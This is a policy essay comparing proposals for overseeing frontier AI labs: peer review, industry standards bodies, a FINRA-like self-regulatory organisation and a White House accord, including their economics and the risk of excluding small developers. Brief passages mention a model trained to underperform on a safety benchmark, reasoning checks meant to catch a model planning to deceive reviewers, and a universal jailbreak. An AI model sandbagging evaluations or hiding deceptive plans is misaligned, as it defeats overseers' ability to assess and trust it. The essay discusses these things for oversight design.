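Hassabis can answer that he always planned for a mandatory stage and has a good reason to delay it. An unreliable test does more harm once it is compulsory, because it can block a safe model or give a dangerous one official approval. But his plan sets no date for the mandatory stage and no measure of success, so labs that liked the voluntary stage could prolong it by arguing that the tests needed more work. The plan could set a date and let officials postpone it only if they published evidence that the tests were unreliable, which would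 meet most of Bengio's objection.

### From federal oversight to a private plan

The essay won support from people who seldom agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and both Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

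The White House was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report of 20 July, describes a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, which was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by that summer's improvised interventions. Both industries would help set the standards. The president's chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources could not say what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

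The idea also gained some unlikely conservative support. In September 2025, the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable private government. A year later, its article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that a FINRA-like body might suit frontier AI, which moves faster than ordinary federal rule-making.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed forming a standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks began before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

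Other developers objected. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the body, as Hadas Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to those labs writing them.

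By late September, the three companies were planning to go ahead without the government. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which describes further reporting by The Information. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of 28 September, the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have. They were considering candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

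The plan still uses FINRA as a model, but losing federal oversight makes the two less alike than that suggests. Stockbrokers have to obey FINRA because federal law requires membership, and the SEC supervises FINRA. The proposed authority could write equally strict rules, but a lab that failed its tests could resign and release the model anyway. Members could agree by contract to pay penalties or accept a delay, which would give the rules some force, but those contracts would not bind labs that stayed out. The compulsory stage that Hassabis described would still need the government.

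### Thomas's compulsory organisation

Thomas had proposed a stronger version in April 2026, when he was a student at Harvard Law School, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. His argument starts with the competition between labs. A company that spends longer on safety releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for the next one. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He says OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on testing before release.

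A voluntary standard doesn't solve this problem, because the company most willing to take risks has the most to gain by staying out. Thomas therefore proposes that Congress require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation supervised by a new agency. The Frontier Model Forum would become that organisation, and Musk's xAI would have to join. Fees from the labs would pay for the work, so it would not depend on yearly appropriations from Congress.

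The organisation would draft the rules, and the agency would have the final say over the rules and their enforcement. This arrangement is partly a constitutional necessity, because under the private nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give governmental power to a private body unless a public authority keeps control of it. The rules could require a minimum testing period, outside audits or a minimum share of revenue for safety work. A lab that broke them could face a fine, temporary suspension of its model or, in an extreme case, a ban from the business.

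Thomas illustrates the system with a model that crosses a biological-risk threshold. He gives no figures, so suppose the benchmark runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and a lab's new model scores 68. The lab must then submit the results of further safety tests before launch. If they show that the model only repeats textbook biology, the launch can go ahead. If they show that it gives usable help with a weapon, the lab must reduce the danger, for example by removing the knowledge or adding a filter, or the organisation blocks the release.

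If the lab releases the model without finishing this process, the organisation can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the organisation does nothing, perhaps because the lab is an influential member, the agency could ask a court to suspend the model, provided Congress had given it that power.

A fine deters a lab only if it outweighs what the lab gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns the lab $400 million and the fine is $100 million. Even if the lab expected to be fined every time, it would still gain $300 million. If it had an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter it. Suspension works better because it takes away the early sales.

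Three months later, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas filled in several missing parts. The organisation's own staff would audit how labs choose data, train their models and monitor them after release. Models that a lab used only internally would also have to pass safety tests, which could catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in that a review just before launch would miss. If a model scored 58, just under the invented threshold, staff auditing its training could check whether the lab had trained it to do badly on the benchmark.

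A lab that disputed a finding would first try to settle with the staff. If that failed, it could have a formal hearing and then appeal to the organisation's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. This process is a large improvement on the private negotiations of June 2026, but appeals can take longer than a frontier model's most profitable months. Thomas does not say whether a disputed model could stay on sale during an appeal. If it could, a lab might appeal just to gain time. If it couldn't, a mistaken finding could cost the lab most of the model's value before a judge saw the case.

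The revision also shifted some power to the government. The organisation would still run the tests that a model must pass before deployment and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring. The government agency would focus on major violations that warranted large fines or the suspension of a model already in use. Thomas suggested building this agency from the part of CAISI that evaluates models before release. An article from the Cato Institute describes a similar division, in which the private organisation could recommend that a model lose its safety certificate, but a federal agency would make the final decision on any action that could block the model. The article also warns that the history of securities regulation gives reason to doubt that the roles would stay this separate.

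Thomas also changed the funding. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than government salary rules allow. To raise the money, he replaced the labs' fees with a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make it harder for any single lab to threaten the organisation's budget. The funding would still not be fully independent of the labs, because Google and SpaceX both develop frontier models and supply computing power to others.

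Fully implementing any of this would require an act of Congress. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the group's testing standards, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed them.

### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities has gone further in practice than any other arrangement, but it is formally the weakest. Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed for its xAI business. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive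 order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) sums up the accord's legal status with a phrase from the launch, "morally binding".

Under the accord, each company committed to adopt technical controls on its models, set up an internal team to monitor their safety, hire an external auditor and have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The accord gave no dates. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told the labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

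The dates come from a meeting between the task force and the companies on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them from a White House statement. Each company has agreed to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then, a weaker commitment than the others.

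The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they cover hiring an auditor and set no date for finishing the audit. The accord also has no penalties for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Semafor, which broke the news, called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If an auditor found a serious danger, it could report the danger to the company, but only the company could decide to hold back the model.

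Another difficulty is that the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for internal standards, so an auditor hired on the last permitted day may have no finished standard to check against until the end of January. Each company will then have its own standard, so two labs could adopt very different limits on the same danger, and their auditors could truthfully report that both had complied.

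Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a broader version of this criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), for the Brookings Institution. He argues that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His earlier *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses that labs need to make decisions with the public interest in mind. Auditing a company against its own rules does little to ensure this, because the company can follow them all and still accept risks that the public would refuse. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

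Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a critic of that summer's interventions, is more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", though he says it leaves questions unanswered. Because the White House and the companies published the accord, a developer that did not attend the signing can read the promises and copy them, which is one clear advantage over the federal testing framework.

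The accord may also have more force than its wording suggests. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and it can also pressure a company that breaks a promise made beside the president. But such pressure depends on officials' goodwill, not on a published rule, which is what critics disliked about de facto licensing.

### Would self-regulation be too lenient?

Critics say all these plans go easy on the companies that pay for them. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation "is not viable" because it inevitably creates conflicts of interest, and the technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's proposal "self-serving", Kahn reports. In September Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of labs policing themselves, according to Stan's article on the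 Standards Authority. FINRA has faced similar complaints about its treatment of large brokerages.

Industry money can lead a regulator to set low standards or not enforce them. Labs have some reason to prevent this because they fear a backlash against the whole industry, but they would bear only part of the damage from a serious accident and nearly all the cost of a delayed launch. So even labs that sincerely wanted a common standard might choose one that was too loose for everyone else.

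Thomas replies that technology companies already have enormous influence over AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make them argue in public. He also expects its members to demand enforcement against one another. Any given rule burdens some labs more than others, so usually at least one lab will want its rivals held to it. This argument is persuasive when a rule affects labs unequally, but if a rule would delay all of them by a month, they may all prefer to let it lapse. Thomas's stronger safeguard is the agency that can act when the organisation does not. Neither the accord nor the planned Standards Authority has an equivalent.

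Critics who want an agency in charge would have trouble keeping it independent of the president. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter lets the president dismiss the heads of almost every federal agency, but not the Federal Reserve. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that an AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House, whatever its founding law said. He says the same of the body in the Treasury's version of the FINRA plan, which by September would have reported to a Treasury official.

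Gadinis would build on what the labs already do. They publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would stop a launch, and they let some outsiders test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 early and found a universal jailbreak. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models from four labs for a month in the spring of 2026. But Gadinis says the companies cannot themselves supply independent proof that they followed their own procedures. He wants a written standard for all frontier labs and a corps of auditors to check that each lab has met it.

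He takes accounting as his example. The profession set up an international committee to write standards in 1973, and he says it remained a club for a quarter of a century. Then the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001 the people who wrote the standards worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over the standards.

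The example supports Gadinis's claim that private experts can write respected rules without taking orders from a president. But those experts relied heavily on governments, since the SEC's refusal forced the reform and the standards matter to companies because more than 140 jurisdictions require them. A frontier AI standard would also need a government, a large customer or an insurer to insist on it. An audit can confirm that a lab ran every test in the standard even if those tests miss the real danger.

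Thomas draws a different conclusion from the same court ruling. He accepts that any supervising agency will follow the politics of the day, and he relies for independence on a private board whose members the president could not remove. A hostile administration could still veto the board's rules or refuse to act on a violation. Gadinis's plan would give the administration less opportunity to interfere, but a lab that failed its audit would also face weaker enforcement.

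The table compares the main arrangements with Musk's plan and with government licensing.

| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Is joining compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's peer review | Competing labs | Presumably each reviewing lab | Only the developer; rivals can warn the public or complain to the government | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and National Labs | Mostly the AI industry | At first only the developer; later, a failed test would bar the model from the US market | No at first, then required for US release |
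| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not settled; it would set testing standards and certify auditors | Not announced | No power to block a release announced | No law would require it |
| Thomas's SRO | The lab and the SRO's staff | Labs' fees in the April version; a charge on computing suppliers in the July version | The SRO before release; the SRO or the agency afterwards | Yes, above a threshold set under federal law |
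| White House accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | The company | Only the company | No |
| Government licensing | A public agency or auditors it approves | Taxpayers for an agency; labs for private auditors | The public authority | Yes, for models above the threshold |

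## Who would be admitted, and who would write the safety standards?

A developer outside one of these schemes avoids its tests, but it usually has no vote on the standards and misses any boost to its reputation that membership brings. Established labs may therefore want a competitor to join if membership is more of a burden than a privilege, and want to keep it out otherwise.

Membership is an unusually large privilege under Musk's peer review, because members see one another's unreleased models. A developer that trails the leaders would learn the most from that access, and the leaders would have the most to lose by granting it. Musk wants to include the leading companies but has given no criteria for which ones qualify, so existing members would presumably decide who else does.

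### Ways to draw the line

Under Hassabis's proposal, any organisation whose model reached the standards body's "Frontier-class" test scores would become a "Frontier Lab". All other models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. This criterion is fair in one important way, since a lab with thirty employees would have to reach the same scores as Google and wouldn't need anyone's goodwill. Test scores also measure what a model can do, which is more closely related to the danger than the company's size is. But a developer learns the scores only after training the model, and one that wants to avoid review can try to score just below the threshold. The result also depends on which benchmarks the body chooses and how it weighs them, so a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at biology could fall on either side.

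Thomas would instead use thresholds for a company's computing power, revenue and spending on AI research and development, to capture the frontier labs without preventing new ones from entering the market. A company knows these figures long before a launch, so it can prepare. However, he sets no amounts and doesn't say whether a company must exceed all three thresholds or only one. If it must exceed all three, a well-funded startup that has trained a powerful model but sold nothing would stay outside. If one is enough, a bank that spends heavily on AI research might have to join even if it has never built a frontier model. Computing power also becomes a less reliable guide over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less of it.

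A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating frontier companies as a whole, not particular models or uses, and offers sample wording for a statute. One advantage is that the rules can apply while a lab is still training a model or using it internally. A threshold based on the finished model's score would take effect too late for an accident during internal testing, like the Hugging Face break-in.

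The Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas would turn into the compulsory organisation, relies more on judgement. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a launch, and support safety research, including outside evaluations. It must also promise at least three years of financial support.

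These criteria are public, but someone still has to decide whether a company's commitment to safety is "proven". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, representatives of its members make up the operating board, so an applicant is in effect asking its competitors to approve its safety record. The published criteria do not mention an appeal. They also require a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. That is reasonable for an association of companies that want to work on those risks, but it would be hard to defend as a condition for selling a product, because a developer could follow every safety rule and still disagree with the statement.

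Companies needed an invitation to join the White House accord, and one of the signatories drafted it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a text before the lunch on 29 September, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped persuade the other guests. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but their companies did not sign, so their absence from the list does not mean they were shut out. Small labs that were not invited did not have that choice, although Zuckerberg described the accord as one that "the whole industry could come to".

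Governments can widen such a list later. In 2023, eight more companies joined an earlier set of voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The eight included Cohere, whose chief executive now accuses the big American labs of forming a cartel. But a company that depends on an invitation can't know when the next one will come or how to earn it.

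The Forum and the accord each have six companies, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both. The Forum also lists Amazon and Microsoft, while the accord's other signatories are Nvidia and SpaceX. Musk's plan needs a written definition of "leading" companies, since these two groups of them differ by a third.

### A developer six months behind

Suppose the leading developers' best model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of dangerous abilities, and their best score rises by one point a month. A smaller developer reaches each score six months later, so it starts at 54.

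The scores are invented, but the gap is realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, places the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap varies a good deal between developers. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo's gap is almost exactly the one in the example.

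The table shows whether the smaller developer's model would need a review under four thresholds. The number in each cell is the score that triggers a review.

| Month | Leaders' best score | Smaller developer's best score | Fixed threshold | Raised to the leaders' score every quarter | Raised to the leaders' score every year | Leaders' score of 12 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 54 | 60: exempt | 60: exempt | 60: exempt | 48: review |
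| 6 | 66 | 60 | 60: review | 66: exempt | 60: review | 54: review |
| 12 | 72 | 66 | 60: review | 72: exempt | 72: exempt | 60: review |
| 18 | 78 | 72 | 60: review | 78: exempt | 72: review | 66: review |

The fixed threshold starts to apply to the developer after six months. The developer then faces the same tests and delays as the leaders, but has fewer customers to pay for them.

The quarterly threshold never subjects the smaller developer to review. At month 12 its model scores 66, the same as the leaders' model at month 6. The body examined the leaders' model before release, but a model with the same measured abilities now goes on sale without review. The exemption also helps the smaller developer commercially. If review delays each of the leaders' launches by a month and the smaller developer's by nothing, customers wait five months after the leaders' launch for the cheaper equivalent,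 instead of six.

Under the annual threshold, the developer needs a review at month 6, is exempt at month 12 and needs a review again at month 18. If it had a new model ready in month 11, it could avoid the review by waiting a few weeks.

Hassabis wants the benchmarks and thresholds updated regularly to keep pace with AI, but he doesn't say how far below the leading models the threshold should be. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said that within 18 months open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. If open models continue to trail the leading models by several months and the threshold stays level with the leaders, the body would exempt the open models he is worried about.

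A rising threshold is easier to justify for hacking than for biology. When leading companies release a model that finds software flaws, defenders can use it to fix many of them, so a model with the same skill may do less damage six months later. Vaccines and other defences against a biological weapon take longer to prepare, so if one company's model gives usable help with such a weapon, a second company's model with the same ability is likely to be about as dangerous as the first.

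The last column resembles the Frontier Model Forum's own definition. For membership, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore qualify if it is six months behind, but not if it is 13 months behind. The Forum chose a broad definition to include more of the companies that could contribute. Its 2023 launch text, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, defined frontier models as exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Under that definition, a developer that always trailed the leaders could never have qualified.

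A scheme could set one threshold for duties and another for rights. It could require a review at a fixed score, and raise that score only when evidence showed that models at that level were harmless. It could use the broader 12-month definition to decide who may help write the standards. The smaller developer would then have a say from the beginning, six months before its first compulsory review.

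### Writing and changing the tests

Hassabis expects the standards body to update its evaluations regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and to replace benchmarks that are outdated or too easy. As long as labs help write the tests, the ones that take part would have an advantage. An engineer who worked on a test in March would already know what it measures when the company submits a model in May, while an outside developer would be seeing the test for the first time. The body could remove most of this advantage by publishing its methods and some practice questions.

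The secret tests that Hassabis plans for later would treat the labs more equally, but they would be harder to challenge. A developer whose model failed couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous or a question was badly designed. Someone independent would need access to the questions to judge a developer's complaint.

The content of a test can also favour established labs, even if nobody cheats. Hassabis suggests that assessments should check whether a model's reasoning appears in a form that people can read, which would help reviewers notice a plan to deceive them. But a newcomer whose model used less computation by reasoning without words would have to redesign it, while a lab whose models already write out their reasoning would change nothing. The body could reduce this bias by stating the goal, in this case that reviewers can detect deception, and letting developers prove that another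 method achieves it. The newcomer might still fail to prove this, but the decision would depend on safety rather than on resemblance to existing products.

Thomas pays more attention to how rules change. A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A wholesale revision needs public comment and approval first, which often takes a few months. In Thomas's version for AI, updates to benchmarks and evaluation procedures could use the faster process. Full rule proposals would go through public comment and agency review, with a legal deadline of months rather than years.

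The fast route is useful because a test that has leaked onto the internet is worthless, and replacing it shouldn't take months. But a technical update can be a major change for a developer near the threshold. If the organisation lowered the fixed threshold in the example from 60 to 54, the smaller developer would immediately need a review. The agency might reverse the change 60 days later, but a model with only four profitable months would have lost half that time. It would be better to use the fast route for replacing old questions with equally difficult ones, and the slow route for any change to a threshold, pass mark or admission rule.

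Thomas expects would-be competitors and their investors to use the comment period to identify anticompetitive rules before they take effect. That is a safeguard on the slow route, but on the fast route their comments arrive after the rule is in force, which is another reason to reserve the fast route for small corrections.

### Who would sit on the board

Under Thomas's plan, each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency would have to approve. He notes that the SEC requires the existing financial organisations to have a majority of independent directors, but for AI he asks only for a balance and strong independent representation. With the dozen members he expects, an independent majority would mean a board of at least 25, including 13 independent directors, and each new member would require one more independent director. It would be simpler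 for the companies to elect a few representatives, but then the largest labs might fill all the industry seats.

Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have representatives. The open-source seat could give smaller developers a voice, but only if the rules specify who may fill it. Otherwise it could go to an executive from Amazon, which has also released an open-weight model but would be unlikely to defend small developers' interests.

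Even an independent majority may not stay independent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy note that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. Critics still worry about what the three call "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. On an AI board, a professor with no ties to industry might later advise a lab or accept free computing power for research. A check at appointment would miss this, so members would need to disclose their interests every year and give up such arrangements while they serve.

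Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mainly advise separating three jobs from the start: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. No money from AI companies should fund the definitions, but the companies could fund shared tools, for example through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that develops AI benchmarks. A lab that threatened to withdraw its money could then disrupt the tools but would not have the same leverage over the people setting the standard.

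They also want the industry's funding commitments to include access to its models. Labs now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Access affects the quality of the standards as well as their enforcement, because evaluators who can examine only three companies' models will probably write tests that suit those three.

Thomas and the three analysts disagree most about who should write the rules. Thomas would borrow research and safety staff from the labs to serve on the technical committees that write audit rules, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only inside the companies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy agree that expertise has become concentrated there, but they would make AI evaluation a separate profession, which would in time give the body more experts to choose from. Until then, excluding lab staff completely could produce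 rules that don't fit how developers train models.

Who sits on these committees may matter more than the number of seats on the board, because the board will often vote on text a committee has already shaped. One compromise would let lab employees explain their methods and comment on drafts in writing, but allow only people without ties to a lab to vote on the committee's final text. Publishing the comments would let outsiders see whether a rule that suits one company began as that company's suggestion.

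Members could also influence which risks are measured. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They add that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept standards from an industry-funded American organisation. They therefore propose giving allied governments and public-interest groups seats from the beginning. These members could raise neglected risks, but a body that tested for every social effect of AI would struggle to finish a review in 30 days.

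### Limiting the insiders' influence

While review is voluntary and membership brings prestige, a high threshold helps established labs because it keeps membership exclusive. Hassabis told Axios that a "frontier" designation would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Once review is compulsory and delays launches, a low threshold helps them more, because their competitors have to wait too. An independent majority should therefore set the threshold at both stages, and publish the criteria and its reasons before it knows which companies' next models will cross the threshold.

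Thomas thinks the danger of incumbents using the rules to protect themselves is smaller in AI than in stockbroking. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance would add little by comparison. That may be true of a company that can already spend billions, but a lab that can afford compliance could still lose several months if its competitors chose an unsuitable test or took too long to review its application.

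Published admission criteria need to be specific enough for a company to predict whether it would be admitted. A company can arrange to publish a safety policy and have its latest model evaluated by outsiders, but "a proven commitment to AI safety" is too vague a requirement. The organisation should also decide by a deadline and give written reasons for a refusal. A rejected applicant could then take those reasons to a supervising agency with the power to admit it.

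An agency is especially important where the public cannot see the evidence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that a frontier test, unlike any FINRA examination to date, may produce findings that are national security secrets. They want the body to have a secure way of handling such findings from its first day. Public comment can't correct a biased test that the public isn't allowed to read, but agency officials with security clearance could examine the test on a developer's behalf.

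The lack of a federal supervisor is therefore a serious weakness in the Standards Authority that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are preparing. Even if the Authority published its criteria, appointed an independent majority and invited comments on its rules, a developer it treated unfairly would have no agency to turn to. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

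Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which led the September letter against the secret federal framework, would have the government write the standards. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes that a regulator set minimum safety standards after considering industry practice, and that the rules cover only a handful of well-resourced frontier developers. The labs would lose their votes on the standards but would still influence them as the main source of technical advice. Small developers would be exempt, and those approaching the threshold would at least deal with a regulator that did not compete with them.

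## How could small developers be shut out without a legal barrier?

Musk's peer review, the planned Standards Authority and the White House accord would all leave a small developer legally free to release its models. But the developer could end up short of money, time, customers or information that companies inside the arrangement have. Two ideas from economics help explain how: club goods, which members share and can deny to everyone else, and raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by making competitors' business more expensive.

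### Club goods

The American economist James Buchanan introduced the concept of club goods in his 1965 article *An Economic Theory of Clubs*. One member's use of a club good leaves it available to the others, but the group can keep out anyone who has not paid (Marciano, 2021, *James Buchanan*).

The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) works through the usual example, a swimming pool. Members have to decide how large a pool to build and how many people to admit. Each new member reduces everyone's share of the cost, but beyond a certain number the pool gets crowded. The best number of members is therefore limited and depends on the size of the pool.

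Safety information doesn't get crowded in the same way, because a seventh company can read a warning about a new jailbreak without making it less useful to the first six. But each new member makes a leak more likely, which gives the club a legitimate reason to stay small. Marciano notes that Buchanan also thought small groups cooperate more easily, because people in them adjust to what the others do. In a large group, each person assumes nobody will respond to what they do, so each leaves the work to others.

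AI labs compete with the developers they might exclude, whereas members of a swimming club don't compete with the neighbours they turn away. Suppose an information-sharing club costs $60 million a year to run, split equally among six members. Admitting six more would cut each member's share from $10 million to $5 million. By Buchanan's reasoning, the club should admit them if the extra risk of leaks would cost each existing member less than the $5 million saved. But if the newcomers would also use the information to take $8 million a year in profit from each existing member, the six would refuse, even if the club worked just as well with twelve.

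Sam Altman has proposed using this kind of exclusion openly. Under his plan, which Axios compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an international forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The purpose is to make outsiders comply, but a developer that could not afford to comply would still lose access.

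### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant company could try to drive out a smaller competitor by selling below cost, but it would lose money faster than the competitor because it sells more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to make competitors' business more expensive. They then produce less, and the dominant company can immediately raise its price or take their customers, so it gains even if they survive. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

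A rule that applies equally to everyone can still shut out small developers. One analysis describes an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small companies, which relied on labour, than for the dominant ones, which relied more on machines.

In their model, one dominant company faces many small competitors. The strategy pays if it lets the dominant company raise its price, without selling less, by more than its own average cost goes up. The possible price rise is

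price rise = c / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s))

where c is the increase in the competitors' cost of serving one more customer, and m is the dominant company's market share. The other two terms are elasticities: d measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and s how strongly the small competitors expand their supply.

With invented values of 0.8 for m, 0.5 for d and 2.5 for s, the price rises by half of c. A rule that added $10 per customer to competitors' costs would let the dominant company charge each customer $5 more. If the rule also added $1 per customer to the dominant company's costs, the company would gain $4 per customer. If customers were four times as sensitive to price, that gain would shrink to $1.

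This model fits a safety filter well, because a filter that runs on every request adds to the cost of serving each customer. A review before release, however, is a fixed cost, the same whether the AI model attracts a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, find that a company can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs even when its own rise as much as its competitors', or more.

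Suppose each company in a market earns $225 million a year before fixed costs when there are three companies, $144 million when there are four and $100 million when there are five. Fixed costs are $120 million per company. Four companies can survive, with a profit of $24 million each, but a fifth would lose money. A review requirement then adds $25 million to each company's fixed costs. Each of the four would then lose $1 million, so one leaves. The remaining three make $80 million each after paying for reviews, more than three times their earlier profit. Even if the fixed costs of one of these three had risen by $80 million instead of $25 million, it would still make slightly more than it did before the requirement.

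The result depends on profits rising faster as the number of companies falls, which Hviid and Olczak find in most standard models of competition between a few firms. It also assumes that the company that raises fixed costs stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak list regulation as one way to raise those costs, and cite an earlier economist's example of American makers of brand-name drugs, who lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would disadvantage generic drugs.

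Neither model includes the benefit of preventing an accident, so neither can show that a safety review is a bad idea. The results are also the same whether the leading companies want to exclude anyone or want safer AI models, so evidence of good intentions doesn't settle whether a scheme excludes small developers.

Shutting out competitors can suppress innovation as well as raise prices. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of AT&T, the former US telephone monopoly. AT&T's laboratories invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company held them back for fear of damaging its business. A 1956 settlement forced it to license more than 7,800 patents, and economists later found a 15% increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. Corrigan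 concedes that too much competition can also discourage invention, because imitators quickly take away the inventor's reward.

He also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same vulnerabilities. This is a safety argument for keeping small developers in the market. The same concern would apply to peer review, because labs that build similar models may overlook the same flaws when they review each other's work.

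### Paying for reviews

The table compares the cost of three reviews a year for two companies. All the figures are invented, including the $10 million price of a review and the 20% profit margin.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
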